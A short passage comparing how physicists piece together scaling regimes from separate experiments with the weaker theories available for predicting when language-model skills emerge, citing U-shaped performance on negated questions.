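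Physicists face the same shortage of data but often have better theories. *Radical scaling* (2025), which compares explosions with the spreading and merging of droplets, notes that a single dataset rarely covers two consecutive regimes. Researchers assemble the whole curve from separate experiments and use mechanical models to predict where one regime gives way to the next. For many language-model skills, researchers know a plausible cause but not how it scales. Zhang and colleagues could explain U-shaped performance on negated questions by two separate skills, but they had no formula for the model size at which the second skill would appear.
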